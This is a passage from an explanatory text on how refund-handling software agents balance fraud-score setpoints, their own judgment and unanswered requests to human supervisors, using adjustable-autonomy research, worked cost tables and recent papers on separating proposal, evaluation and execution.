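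Instructions that tighten a bound need fewer safeguards. If a supervisor writes, "Ask me before paying any claim for jewelry," the agents can follow it at once because it only narrows what they may do. But even this instruction could send reviewers more referrals than they can handle, so the software should estimate the extra work and warn the supervisor.

The third conflict is between a setpoint and the agent's judgment. The fraud model gives a $90 claim a score of 0.4, well below the threshold, but the agent notices that the photograph in the claim also appears in three earlier claims from other customers. The setpoints allow payment but don't require it, so the agent may refer the claim and explain why.

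If instead a claim scores 0.75 and the agent is sure it is honest, the agent can recommend releasing it but can't pay it. The shop should count both kinds of disagreement and record how often people side with the agent. If they usually do, the setpoint or the fraud model needs to change. If agents refer hundreds of claims that score well below the threshold, the threshold no longer describes which claims they refer.

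### What to do when nobody answers

The last step in an order of priority is often for the agent to ask a person, who may not reply. Research on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides alone, treats this as a planning problem. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group a software assistant. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers, and the group used them for more than six months.

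An assistant might not know whether its user will reach a meeting on time. If it asks the user and waits for an answer, the other participants may have to wait too. If it decides alone, it may cancel a meeting the user was about to join. An early version of the assistant committed to one of these choices and failed badly.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. The assistant could ask the user, postpone the meeting by a few minutes to gain time, ask again and finally decide for itself. Software chose the sequence with the best expected result, based on the quality of each decision, the disruption to people and the harm from delay. Planning ahead matters because several short postponements can annoy people more than one long one.

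A refund agent could ask its supervisor and wait for a set time. If no reply comes, it could then act, ask someone else or take a safe default. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is false, and paying it would not break any setpoint. There is an 80% chance that the supervisor is at work and will reply after 15 minutes. Otherwise, the supervisor has gone home and will reply after 16 hours. Asking costs $1 of the supervisor's time, and each hour of waiting costs $4 in goodwill. For now, assume that people always judge the claim correctly.

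Paying a $180 claim immediately has an expected cost of 0.2 × $180 = $36. If the agent asks, waits up to 30 minutes and then pays, the expected cost is

1 + 0.8 × (4 × 0.25) + 0.2 × (4 × 0.5 + 36) = $9.40.

The table compares five strategies for claims of three sizes. Interrupting the second person costs $5, and they reply after another 30 minutes. Telling the customer to expect an answer the next day reduces the cost of further waiting to $1 an hour.

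| Strategy | $10 claim | $20 claim | $180 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay immediately | $2.00 | $4.00 | $36.00 |
| Ask and wait as long as necessary | $14.60 | $14.60 | $14.60 |
| Ask, wait 30 minutes, then pay | $2.60 | $3.00 | $9.40 |
| Ask, wait 30 minutes, then ask a second person | $3.60 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Ask, wait 30 minutes, then tell the customer and keep holding | $5.30 | $5.30 | $5.30 |

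The cheapest strategy is to pay the $10 claim immediately, ask about the $20 claim but pay it if nobody answers, and ask a second person about the $180 claim. If no second person is available, the agent should keep holding the $180 claim and tell the customer.

The 30-minute limit works because, after half an hour without a reply, the agent can infer that the supervisor has gone home. If a reply were equally likely in every minute, however long the agent had already waited, half an hour of silence would give it no reason to change its plan. The shop should therefore base the limit on records of how long people take to answer.

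The figures also depend on how accurate the reviewers' answers are. If reviewers wrongly approve a quarter of the false claims, roughly as people with the best display did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the cost of asking about the $20 claim and then paying rises from $3.00 to $3.80, only 20 cents less than the cost of paying immediately.

A strategy that ends in payment can also attract fraud. Someone who learns that the agents pay after 30 minutes without an answer can file claims at night, and all twenty agents will reach that limit together. The shop can cap the total that agents pay without an answer. If a payment would exceed the cap, the agent must never treat silence as permission and can only ask someone else or keep holding the claim.

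Electric Elves calculated when to ask its users for a decision, but users sometimes wanted to ensure that the decision came to them. Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions. These constraints resemble hard limits because the cost calculation can't override them.

### Applying these ideas to current agents

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, October 2026) separates three steps that many models combine: an agent proposes an action, someone evaluates it, and someone carries out the result. The same proposal can lead to different outcomes depending on how much authority the agent has and how much attention the person is paying. If the agent only advises, the person carries out any proposal they accept, but if the agent asks for authorization, it carries out the accepted proposal itself. A fallback takes over if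 the person is paying too little attention to evaluate anything.

The paper gives an example in which a robot and a person choose among three bridges. Acting alone, the robot achieves a value of 120, and the person, who looks less far ahead, achieves 16.6. If the robot advises the person to take a better bridge and the person accepts, the value is 132. With a probability of acceptance ρ, advice is worth

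132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ),

which exceeds 120 only if ρ is at least about 0.90. At an acceptance rate of 20%, it is worth about 40.

In this example, more acceptance is always better because the robot's advice is good. A refund supervisor who accepts 95% of proposals may find them sound or may not be reading them. Shekhar and colleagues tested the model only in simulation and set the levels of attention themselves, so their work doesn't show how to measure a real supervisor's attention.

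The separation is still useful for recording decisions. For each disputed refund, the shop can store what the agent proposed, who evaluated it, which rule settled the dispute and what the payment system did. If an improper payment goes out, the shop can use the record to tell whether the agent wrongly proposed it, a person wrongly approved it or the software failed to enforce the decision. The shop can also change who approves jewelry claims without changing how agents pay them.

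In a November 2026 report on human-agent systems, Mirsky and colleagues argue that agents built on language models face the problems long studied in research on adjustable autonomy. An agent with access to someone's calendar and email has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, sometimes while earlier actions are still under way. They propose adapting the older decision rules to account for uncertain results from software tools, whether an action is reversible and whether a person is available. They also caution that an agent's pursuit of more autonomy shouldn't replace respect for the limits its user has chosen. They offer these ideas as proposals for research and don't test them in the report.

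One of their suggestions, which the refund shop could easily adopt, is to keep a list of responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the record of the work. For each open question, the list could show which agent asked it, who has to answer, when the wait ends and what happens then. If an agent crashes after asking about a $180 claim, its replacement can see that the question is still open and won't ask again or pay the claim by mistake.
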